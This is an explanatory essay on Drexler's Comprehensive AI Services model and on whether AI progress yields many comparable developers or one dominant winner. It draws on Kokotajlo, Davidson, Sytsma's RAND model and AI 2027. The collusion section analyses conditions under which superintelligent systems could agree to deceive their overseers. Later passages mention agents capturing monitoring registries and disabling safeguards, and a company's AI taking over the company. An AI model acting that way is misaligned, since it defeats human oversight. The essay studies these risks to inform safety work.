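A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. One of his main examples is translation. A translator takes in a text, puts out a text, and is then finished. To do this superbly, it would need to know a great deal about the world, because people write about sport, chemistry and each other's motives. Drexler argues that a system can have all this knowledge and still do only a small, bounded job. Google's translation system learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. Google then trained a version that handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters than the single-pair model, and it still only translated the sentences it received.

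To build the translator, developers choose a design for the network, collect text, train the network, test the result and correct the errors that users report. Each of these steps is also a task, and by 2017 programs were already doing some of them, such as searching for better network designs and training algorithms. A program that finds a good design for a translator provides a service to the developers. If its methods also work for other systems, they speed up development of the next image classifier, and perhaps of the next program that searches for designs.

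In his general argument, Drexler assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a bit at a time. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so he concludes that advances in AI will automate and speed up those as well. The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the first assumption, and the argument does not specify the order or pace of automation.

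Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities on request, and argues that no single program needs to have it. When a client asks for something new, one service works out what the client wants, others propose designs, and others build, test and criticise the result. Drexler intends the "comprehensive" in CAIS to cover as much as the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

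Drexler still expected something like an intelligence explosion. He called automated research the most direct path to one and saw no obvious limit to its speed. But he expected the improvement to be spread across a technology base of algorithms, tools and training methods, without any system having to modify itself. He thought waiting for a self-improving agent had made people complacent, because the feedback they were worried about had already begun.

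CAIS is therefore not an argument for slow takeoff. Drexler warned that misuse, accidents and economic disruption would probably arrive sooner than people expected. He also estimated that a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second probably equals or exceeds a human brain's raw computing capacity, so a hardware shortage would not necessarily slow progress. He thought people could keep control even if AI advanced quickly, because a better algorithm doesn't directly affect the world until somebody builds an application with it. Machines could do most of the basic research while people concentrated on supervising applications, where finding out what clients want is already part of the job.

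### Competition between AI systems

Most of Drexler's writing on competition concerns AI systems that compete to serve the same client. He argued against the common assumption that a group of very capable AIs would in effect behave as one agent, and thought the case for it was extraordinarily weak. A person can put the same question to one member of a group and then to its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. A developer can also have one system propose a design, a second look for flaws and a third offer an alternative. Engineers already use independent reviewers and mock attackers in this way, and Drexler thought the practice would still work with superintelligent systems.

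The obvious worry is that the systems might agree to deceive everybody. Drexler's chapter on collusion considers superintelligent systems that only answer questions, and lists conditions that help or hinder such an agreement:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| there are few systems | there are many |
| it works even if some refuse to join | one refusal spoils it |
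| the systems have similar histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| they decide repeatedly and can all see what the others do | each decides once and sees little of the others |
| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Developers can create the conditions on the right, and Drexler thought they would often want to anyway, because varied proposals and critics produce better answers.

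Of these conditions, variety among the critics matters more than their number. Suppose a false answer succeeds only if every critic lets it pass, and each critic has a 20% chance of exposing it. With one critic, the false answer succeeds 80% of the time. With ten critics who act independently, it succeeds 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. If the ten critics are copies that all react the same way, it again succeeds 80% of the time.

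A single company could arrange all this by itself, perhaps more easily than a market could, since it decides what each of its systems learns and which other systems it can communicate with. If Drexler is right about collusion, that is good for safety, but it has no bearing on how many companies there will be.

Drexler's chapter on competitive pressure covers rival organisations, including companies and armed forces. He expected them to hand tactical decisions to AI where speed is critical, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but to keep strategic decisions for themselves. Strategic decisions allow more time, mistakes in them are more serious, and a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer its owner a list of excellent options. In an emergency, the owner could choose quickly from the list.

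This is less reassuring than it sounds, because whoever writes the list has much of the power, and a leader who picks from it in a hurry may be in charge only in name. Drexler would reply that competing advisers can each write a list. The chapter also assumes that rivals exist. It explains how people might stay in control of their organisations while competing, but gives no reason to think the competitors will be evenly matched.

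### Dominance, stability and centralisation

Bostrom described cognitive "superpowers", such as exceptional skill at hacking, strategy or developing technology. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if it far exceeds the rest of the world combined in that skill, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler distinguished these from what he called supercapabilities, which are enormous by present standards but may be common in their own time. Superintelligence guarantees supercapabilities, but whether an agent also has a superpower depends on what others can do.

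Drexler wrote that using AI for AI research could open a large gap between the first and second contenders in a race, and that a big enough lead in economic production, hacking or strategy could then provide a decisive strategic advantage. A single winner is therefore possible in a world of AI services, and it would use a large collection of services under its control.

Drexler also described how people might keep a world with many powerful systems stable. Before anyone built a dangerous agent, people would use superintelligent services to design defences, test them in mock attacks and deploy them alongside extensive surveillance. Defenders could be given far more resources than any attacker. An agent with bad aims would then face a world already prepared for it, and its intelligence alone would not give it a superpower.

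The plan depends on preparation that nobody opposes, and Drexler left open who would own the defences. He hoped that powerful, risk-averse actors would find enough common interest to set them up. If the defences could stop every challenger, the result would closely resemble a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, which includes arrangements that enforce only a few background rules. However, Drexler rejected the more familiar plan of letting one AI with good values take over the world. He thought people could not agree on the values and would not trust the system, and that other powers would probably act first to stop it.

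Drexler came closest to predicting many developers in a chapter called "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed". The "box" is the sealed computer that researchers use to confine a superintelligence in many thought experiments. Drexler found it hard to imagine that one box would ever contain more AI capability than the world outside, because research was spread over many groups and the technology was becoming more varied. This is a reason to doubt that one system will far exceed all others, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one company will, because a company can own many systems.

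The next chapter, "R&D automation is compatible with both strong and weak centralization", addresses this question. Many independent groups were doing AI research at the time, and Drexler thought this could continue as research was automated. But he expected automation to increase the advantages of private tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. If progress became very steep and depended on private tools, wide gaps could open between competitors, "effectively centralizing strong capabilities in a leader".

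Suppose, for example, that a research cycle has ten steps that take a week each, and that an automated step takes almost no time. A company that has automated two steps finishes a cycle in eight weeks, while a rival that has automated one needs nine, so the leader is 12.5% faster. Once the leader has automated nine steps and the rival eight, their cycles take one week and two weeks, so the leader is twice as fast, although it is still one step ahead. If the rival can buy or copy the missing tool, the advantage disappears.

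Drexler recommended neither centralising AI abilities nor dividing them among several organisations. He noted that centralisation might make control easier, while dividing complementary abilities would make the organisations depend on one another and could make their work more transparent.

### From many systems to many owners

Drexler's model describes an economy with a thousand AI services equally well whether a thousand companies own one each or one company owns them all. It therefore supports the expectation of comparable developers only if several other things are also true, most of which concern markets.

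First, several organisations have to be able to afford the work. Drexler said that access to large-scale computing would be critical to competing in AI development. His estimate about the brain applies mainly to running a finished system, so it doesn't show that anyone with a good machine could take part. He accepted that training could cost far more, but replied that the developer can spread the cost over any number of copies. That makes AI cheap to use, but not to develop. He never argued that several organisations would be able to pay for the most advanced work.

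New methods also have to reach the followers before the leader moves on to something better. Drexler described how widely research was distributed at the time and explained how private tools might change that. He did not estimate how quickly methods spread or say why they would keep spreading once they became extremely valuable.

A third requirement is that size should not bring too great an advantage, but Drexler's own chapter on learning suggests that it does. He observed that a manufacturer of self-driving cars collects experience from the whole fleet, trains an improved system centrally and sends it to every car, rather than leaving each car to learn individually. A fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. If one company has a million cars and another has ten thousand, the first gathers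 experience a hundred times as fast. Spending a billion dollars on development works out at $1,000 per car for the larger company and $100,000 per car for the smaller one.

Drexler used this to show, convincingly, how AI learning differs from human learning. But in a market it favours whichever company is already biggest. That advantage has limits. The ten-millionth hour of driving on the same motorway probably teaches much less than any of the first thousand, and a smaller company might buy data or find a method that needs less of it. Still, anyone who uses CAIS to predict many developers has to argue that these limits matter more than the advantage of size, and Drexler did not make that argument.

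Companies that led in different AI services might still not be comparable. Suppose one has the best translation system, another the best driving system and a third the best system for automating AI research. The third could use its system to develop other services, so it could enter the others' markets much more easily than they could enter its own. To keep up, the others would need research systems of similar strength, or the right to use the third company's on equal terms. Counting the companies that sell AI services reveals little about whether they have either.

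Robin Hanson's February 2019 post *How lumpy AI services?* was one of several early replies to the report listed in an Effective Altruism Forum entry (Pablo 2022). The lumpiness of AI progress could affect whether developers need to trade with each other. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, many companies will probably find some of them and have something to trade. If most of it comes in a few large pieces, such as a fully automated research system, the company that gets one first may not need to trade with anybody. Drexler showed that general ability can be made of small pieces, but people could still combine them into one very valuable product.

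Ownership matters more if Drexler is right about safety. He writes in his preface that the report makes problems with what AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, and draws attention to what people might choose to do with them. Obedient services remove one obstacle to dominance by a single company or government, the danger that its own systems will turn against it.

### Whether services would turn into agents

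Most of Drexler's critics focused more on whether services would remain separate and bounded than on who would own them. The writer Gwern Branwen had already made a general case that they would not in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that a system free to act would work faster than a tool that has to wait for a person, and would also learn better because it could choose what data to collect and how to use its computing time.

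In a summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah (2019) agreed that he expected comprehensive services before AGI, because structured systems tend to arrive earlier and need less computing power. But he also expected a single integrated agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one. He cited computer vision and language processing as precedents, and said that robotics seemed to be going the same way. He thought services would still be useful then for testing an agent, looking for signs of long-term planning and helping to constrain it.

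Richard Ngo, another early critic, had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. He agreed that services would become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did, but doubted that they would stay separate. He thought Drexler had probably underestimated how far they would converge on something like a single agent with goals. On this view, CAIS might describe the first stage of advanced AI well but be less accurate about the stage when AI becomes really dangerous.

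In his report, Drexler gives several answers to such objections. One is that training a single system end to end on every task is hard even to define, because conversation, driving and AI research have different inputs, outputs and standards of success. He also thought that separate components could learn from a wider range of situations. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a driving system would do better to use a general model of how people behave than to learn only from driving.

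Another answer is that CAIS already covers whatever an agent can do, because comprehensive services include the service of coordinating all the others behind one interface. This shows that a collection of services could in principle do everything an agent does, but Shah's objection was that the agent would do it better. Coordination takes time and loses information, and how much it does so can't be settled by definition.

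Drexler conceded that people could combine services into a unified agent and that competition might produce dangerous agents without anybody intending it. He saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and he expected people to build AGI agents unless something actively prevented them. His main claim was that by the time such agents appeared, the world would have, or could easily have, superintelligent services for advice and defence. Ngo and Shah largely accepted this order of events, so they disagreed with Drexler mainly about how much protection those services would provide.

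*Reframing Superintelligence* came out a month before OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-2. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years later, says the report's main omission was foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The post's author got the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, but adds that Drexler may not have intended this.

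Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after GPT-4 was released. He still thought its abstract picture fitted reality quite well, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He took comfort in how easily developers could adapt a general model to a narrow role. He admitted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that one system with such broad abilities would be too complicated. He also admitted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would build them. He expected the main danger to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

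Foundation models also make the question of who owns the AI harder for anyone relying on CAIS. Suppose there are a thousand tasks, and training a separate model for each costs $10 million. A small company can afford to compete in one task, but covering all of them costs $10 billion. Suppose instead that a single general model costs $1 billion and adapting it to each task costs $100,000. Covering every task then costs $1.1 billion, and a newcomer can start a service for $100,000 if someone else provides the general model. There may then be far more services and service companies than before, all depending on the few developers who can afford to train a general model.

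### Many agents under one owner

By 2026, general models were working as agents in teams much larger than most human research groups. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. About 10,000 of its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

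This supports the part of Drexler's argument that says a large group of systems can divide up a problem, so no single agent has to do all the work. But one company developed all of the roughly 10,000 agents, decided what they worked on and published the result.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the most direct recent successor to Drexler's report. It cites CAIS as a precedent for its patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In the paper's example, a network can produce a financial report even if no single agent could. One agent manages the job, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse trends.

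Their economic argument is that the best general model costs too much for most tasks. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, so there will be demand for many specialised agents and for systems that send each task to the right one. They also argued that no model came close to the full range of human abilities. Most models at the time had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks, meaning they failed at least half of the tasks that take a skilled person longer than that. This second argument has weakened quickly, as METR's November 2026 update put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The cost argument still holds, since a company has little reason to use its strongest model for simple tasks such as sorting invoices.

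Tomašev and colleagues worry more about this prospect than Drexler did. He presented services largely as a safer alternative to a general agent, while they fear that a general intelligence could emerge from a network without anyone noticing. This could happen gradually, as agents acquire more skills, or suddenly, if someone introduced a much better system for dividing work among existing agents. Ability may therefore not grow smoothly even when it is spread over many systems.

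They also mention that the agents may be copies of one base model, and count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against each other. For Drexler's purposes this is a problem, because similarity is one of the conditions he says make collusion easier. Copying lets a company run a very large team cheaply, but it can also leave the company with ten thousand critics that all miss the same mistake. The company can restore some of the variety, but only by deliberately giving the copies different instructions, information and training.

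Their proposed remedy is a controlled market in which agents trade with one another under rules. It builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies such markets by whether they are designed or arise spontaneously, and by how freely they connect with the ordinary economy. At one extreme, agents take part in the human economy, which the paper predicts will happen by default. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also takes up the patchwork idea, and points out that checking each agent does not establish that the whole system is safe. The risks of interacting AI systems have become their own research field.

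The proposal would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have an unforgeable identity tied to the verified legal identity of the person or company that owns it. Regulators could then see when thousands of apparently separate traders belonged to one company. Other measures are meant to stop any single agent, group of agents or owner from acquiring an outsized share of power and computing resources.

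Such limits would be unnecessary if a market of many agents stayed decentralised on its own. The limits also require a central registry, monitors and someone with the authority to shut agents down. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of this system and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

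## How gradual progress could still produce one winner

Many people who accepted Christiano's case for slow takeoff concluded that no single project could dominate, because others would always be close behind. Daniel Kokotajlo challenged that conclusion in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (August 2019). Kaj Sotala had already separated the speed of takeoff from the question of whether one project could dominate in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), but Kokotajlo started from Christiano's own forecast. He had heard Christiano describe the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Even if that forecast was right, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would at some point be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

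### A thirty-year lead in a few months

Kokotajlo asked how far ahead of everybody else a country would have had to be to defeat them all at some point in the last 300 years. He borrowed Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910, and that on several occasions the strongest state could have beaten the whole world of thirty years before. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No great power ever got thirty years ahead of the others, so they kept one another in check.

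If history runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo thought leads of that size were fairly normal in technology, and that a leader could keep one for several years. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but it had to guard an entire economy for decades, whereas an AI company has to guard one organisation for a few years. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also didn't expect a shortage of money to force the leader to sell its discoveries, since DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

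In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, using everyone else's published research while keeping their own secret. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut its lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. However, at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. It reaches his thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

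Readers also disputed the historical examples. One argued that Germany's tanks of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because industry then could not have supplied them. The same reader noted that the United States invaded Afghanistan with a large technological advantage and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have taken western Europe first and reorganised its industry, but he wasn't sure what to conclude from Afghanistan. Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo had moved from countries to companies. A country thirty years ahead is ahead in everything, whereas an aircraft manufacturer sent back thirty years would know how to build better planes but lack the materials and parts that other companies used to supply.

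A project's size also matters. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for roughly 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double almost 17 times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's resources when he landed, and ruled the country three years later. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks income alone decides the outcome, but it no longer compares powers of similar size, as the thirty-year figure did.

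### What a fixed lag is worth

The arithmetic behind Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on the history. Suppose capability doubles every d months and a rival is L months behind. The leader's capability, as a multiple of the rival's, is then

ratio = 2^(L/d)

If one developer is six months behind another, the leader's capability is 1.4 times the follower's when capability doubles every year, 2 times when it doubles every six months and 64 times when it doubles every month. A fixed lag can therefore become a very large lead in capability without any sudden jump.

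METR's time horizon, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measures AI progress by the length of tasks models can do. METR earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, whereas Kinniment and colleagues estimated about 3.6 months in November 2026. Leads between developers have recently lasted about three months at most. With a three-month lead, the leader's horizon would be about 1.35 times the follower's at the old pace and 1.8 times at the new one. At the new pace, if the leader's best model can do 27-hour tasks, the follower's can do tasks of about 15 hours.

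The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That would put the ratio between about 1.7 and 1.9. Progress outside the benchmark is less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If horizons for ordinary work double more slowly, a three-month lag produces a ratio below 1.8.

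Even an exact ratio of 1.8 would compare only the length of tasks the models can complete. A business whose jobs all take an hour gains nothing from a model that can work for 27 hours instead of 15, while a business with a 20-hour job that it can't divide might pay many times as much for the 27-hour model. A developer's income also depends on cost, reliability, how many copies of the model it can run and whether customers trust it.

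Military power follows even less directly from a lead in AI. In a podcast episode by Luisa Rodriguez, two guests argue that AI may improve a country's ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, but that near-certainty of success will remain extremely hard to get because nobody can rehearse a first strike on the actual target. A strike that destroys 95% of 200 warheads leaves ten. The guests don't rule out dominance, and they think the most plausible way to achieve it is a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. But a large lead in AI might still leave a nuclear-armed rival able to retaliate.

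### Trade, secrecy and Kokotajlo's correction

Christiano's main reply was about trade. Companies let others use their inventions for money, which they spend on further inventions, computing power and access to other companies' technology. A project that sells nothing has to do without these. Moonshot projects could ignore the rest of the economy in 2019 because they made little of value, but in a boom driven by AI, a company that traded would improve far faster than one that used its discoveries only in-house.

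Kokotajlo thought this was true only in the long run, since investors could support a secretive project for several years. That would be harder in the fast-growing economy Christiano describes, where someone rich enough to fund the leading project one year may be too poor to fund it the next. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole growing economy and spending the money on its own secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, so their remaining disagreement was mainly about companies.

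Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that a company might sell AI services without revealing how they work, much as Google does with search. This weakens Christiano's reply, because such a company gets the income from trade while keeping its secrets.

By January 2021, Kokotajlo had found a different mistake, which he thought none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has ten secret ideas and its rival gains access to ten new ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If general progress becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains a hundred ideas a year. The same ten secrets then give the leader a lead of about five weeks, and it would need a hundred to stay a year ahead.

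Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. This represents two projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

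In the capability formula, how a lead changes depends on how much developers share their advances. Suppose a leader starts six months ahead when capability doubles once a year. At one extreme, each developer relies entirely on its own work, and the follower stays six months behind. At the other, every new advance is public and multiplies both developers' capability equally, so the ratio of their capabilities stays the same.

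| Doubling time | Ratio if all progress is private | Lag if all new progress is public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 months |
| 1 month | 64 | 2 weeks |

Gradual progress is compatible with either column. People who inferred many powers from slow takeoff had something much closer to the second in mind, because they usually pictured progress that was widely shared as well as smooth. Kokotajlo accepted that his correction led to nearly the opposite conclusion from his original argument. The more widely a takeoff is spread among participants, the more it tends to erode the leader's advantage automatically.

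He still thought a single winner was possible. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to win. He also said that a company would not need to fight the United States government if it could gain control of it, with AI's help, through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. He usually imagined that the company's own AI had taken over the company first.

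### What lengthens and shortens the lag

Kokotajlo's review lists several forces that lengthen a lead. The leader can use discoveries that others lack, and it attracts talent and investment because people know it is ahead. It may also lobby for regulations that keep newcomers out, and it may collect more data as more people use its product. The review also lists forces that shorten a lead, namely leaks and the income lost by not selling.

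People disagree about whether theft can keep up with accelerating research. Kokotajlo expected it to lag behind, because it still depends partly on people getting into an organisation and gaining its trust. A reader added that a follower who steals the leader's code may not have time to learn to use it well, since thirty years was enough to master a stolen industrial process but four months might not be. Another reader thought automated testing would speed up this kind of learning too. A third pointed to the battleship era, when a new design gave its inventor only a brief advantage because every country with enough shipyards soon copied it. If AI is similar, the durable leads will belong to whoever has the most computing power and can use a stolen method at once. In that case, a follower with money can buy the computing power it needs to catch up, but one without money gains little from theft.

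Secrecy already limits what outsiders can learn about the pace of research. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks rivals would benefit from this information, though the redactions don't establish that it is worth much.

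AI that does research could lengthen the lag between developers or leave it unchanged, depending on who has it. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. If a leader is three months ahead when its research becomes twice as fast, a rival that gets the same speed-up three months later remains three months behind, though each month now contains twice as much progress. If the rival doesn't get the speed-up for a year, the leader does two years' worth of work in that time while the rival does one, and ends the year 15 months ahead at the rival's old pace. Much therefore depends on whether the tools that speed up research are on sale, because a leader that sells its best coding model to everyone gives away some of the advantage it would keep by using the model only internally.

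### Davidson's estimates of takeoff speed

Applying the formula to a takeoff also requires knowing how fast capability will grow. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

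Davidson measured the distance between 20% automation and full automation in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles effective compute. His central guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first 20%. Takeoff lasts as long as developers take to cover this distance, which they do by spending more, using better chips and finding better algorithms. AI speeds up their progress as it takes over parts of the work.

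He thought the takeoff was about as likely to last more than three years as less, and that superintelligence would probably follow within a year of full automation. The table combines his estimates with a three-month lead, assuming that effective compute grows at a steady rate throughout.

| Length of takeoff | Davidson's probability that takeoff is shorter | Leader's effective compute relative to a rival three months behind |
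|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 80% | 1.3 times |
| 3 years | 50% | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 25% | 10 times |
| 3 months | 10% | 10,000 times |

In Davidson's model, growth accelerates during takeoff, so the true ratio would be smaller at the beginning and larger at the end. The model estimates how long takeoff lasts, but it treats AI development as a single worldwide effort without rival laboratories, so the three-month lead comes from outside the model. Still, one expert's uncertainty about takeoff speed is wide enough to include both a world of near-equal developers and a world with one winner.

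Later work paid more attention to software, which can improve without more chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that recent software progress was equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) reports that in Eth and Davidson's scenarios, automating AI research makes software progress three to six times as fast, which shortens the doubling time to one or two months. A three-month lead would then be equivalent to having 2.8 to 8 times as much computing power, compared with 1.4 times at the old rate. Cotra estimates that algorithms at Anthropic already improve two to three times as fast as before, which reaches the low end of the predicted three- to sixfold speedup while people still do part of the research. METR's findings led Davidson to expect full automation sooner.

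Davidson also argued in 2025 that one country might come to dominate by growing faster than the rest of the world, even without winning a war or making a breakthrough that others couldn't copy.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, built a formal model of this idea. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it concerns only resources and does not require the leader to be able to conquer anyone.

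The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and AI that can replace human labour completely. It tracks three gaps between them, each measured as the logarithm of a ratio: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they have deployed it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it (h). The gaps change as follows:

change in x = φ + λ₁x + βz

change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ(z − h)

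change in h = ψ + λ₃h + μy

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative λ means that imitation and competition close the gap, and at −0.14 they halve it in about five years. A positive λ₁ means that better AI helps produce still better AI. The leader also learns from using its AI (β), uses it more widely as it improves (ρ), and invests part of its extra income, y, in hardware (μ). The τ term slows deployment, but only when deployment has outrun hardware. In that case the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so h replaces z in the first equation.

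Once the head start has faded, the gaps either close or widen. When hardware is plentiful, they close if two conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, the feedback between learning and deployment, βρ, is 0.01, which is below 0.04, so the follower catches up. When both are 0.9, the feedback is 0.81, and the leader pulls away even though its technology keeps spreading to the follower. Permanent divergence therefore doesn't require AI that improves itself.

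A hardware shortage changes the condition for divergence but does not guarantee that the laggards recover. If investment also adjusts quickly, divergence can occur whenever βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). With β still at 0.9 and λ₁ at −0.2, and with λ₃ at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the leader still pulls away, but much more slowly. Its advantage eventually squares about every four and a half years, for example from twofold to fourfold, compared with every year when hardware is plentiful. The leader uses its income to buy hardware, which lets it deploy more AI and learn from doing so.

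Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and followed each for 20 years. The economies converged in about 21% of them, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in just over half. In the remaining 28%, the economies were diverging, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed how often the economies converged.

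These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He draws λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in five eighths of the draws, and with his other ranges, a positive λ₁ always produces divergence. Even when λ₁ is negative, the product λ₁λ₂ can't exceed about 0.11, while βρ averages 0.25. He chose wide ranges to explore what could happen under deep uncertainty, and says the results are not forecasts. But someone who thought AI technology spreads quickly could choose equally defensible ranges and find that most runs converge.

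The upper limit for λ₁ shows how speculative the inputs are. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's rate of software progress, 1.4 a year in logarithms, and assumes that automation makes it four times as fast for the leader alone, which adds 3 × 1.4 a year. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for overall quality and that a quarter of the extra speed survives imitation, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. This is how much faster research would widen the gap each year. The model instead uses it as a rate of feedback, so that a bigger gap widens faster. The two uses give the same yearly increase only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

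The policy experiments are more informative because they compare runs with and without a response from the follower. Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and had the follower step in when the leader's income was five times its own. One package combined restrictions on the leader's hardware with measures to slow its research and reinvestment. In its strongest form, it prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it. Limiting the leader's access to other countries' markets prevented the gap in only 19% and 1% of these runs, respectively. Acting earlier helped, but with self-improving AI, even early and strong measures succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

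These are economies rather than companies, which limits what the model can show about comparable developers. A leading country might have five laboratories of similar strength and still leave every other country behind, in which case the rules binding those five would be a domestic matter. The model also leaves out alliances, detailed trade and the possibility that AI escapes its owners' control. Sytsma cites Kokotajlo's 2019 post to support the idea that gradual progress can produce decisive advantages, but does not cite the later correction. In the model, that correction would mostly make λ₁ more negative, because research that everyone can use helps the follower catch up.

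### *AI 2027* and the polarity problem

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, puts its leading company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. That lead is within or just short of the lower part of the range that Kokotajlo thought sufficient in 2019, and it is larger than most recent leads between real developers. At METR's doubling time for task length, OpenBrain's AI would be able to complete tasks 1.8 to 5.7 times as long as its competitors' AI could.

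OpenBrain's lead becomes more valuable as AI takes over its research. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027, which helps a Chinese company stay about two months behind. By the autumn, AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast, so a two-month lag equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace and leaves a very large gap in capability.

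Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI is progressing as fast as the scenario predicted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR's findings at Anthropic put the acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But Naam calculates that the tasks AI completes with 80% success in the scenario are more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. Both could be right, because a company's models can improve quickly while remaining unreliable at long, messy jobs. Neither comparison tests whether one company will be three to nine months ahead when it matters. Kokotajlo has since co-written *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap in which, according to Lawfare, the United States and China are very open about their AI research. That openness would tend to shorten any lead.

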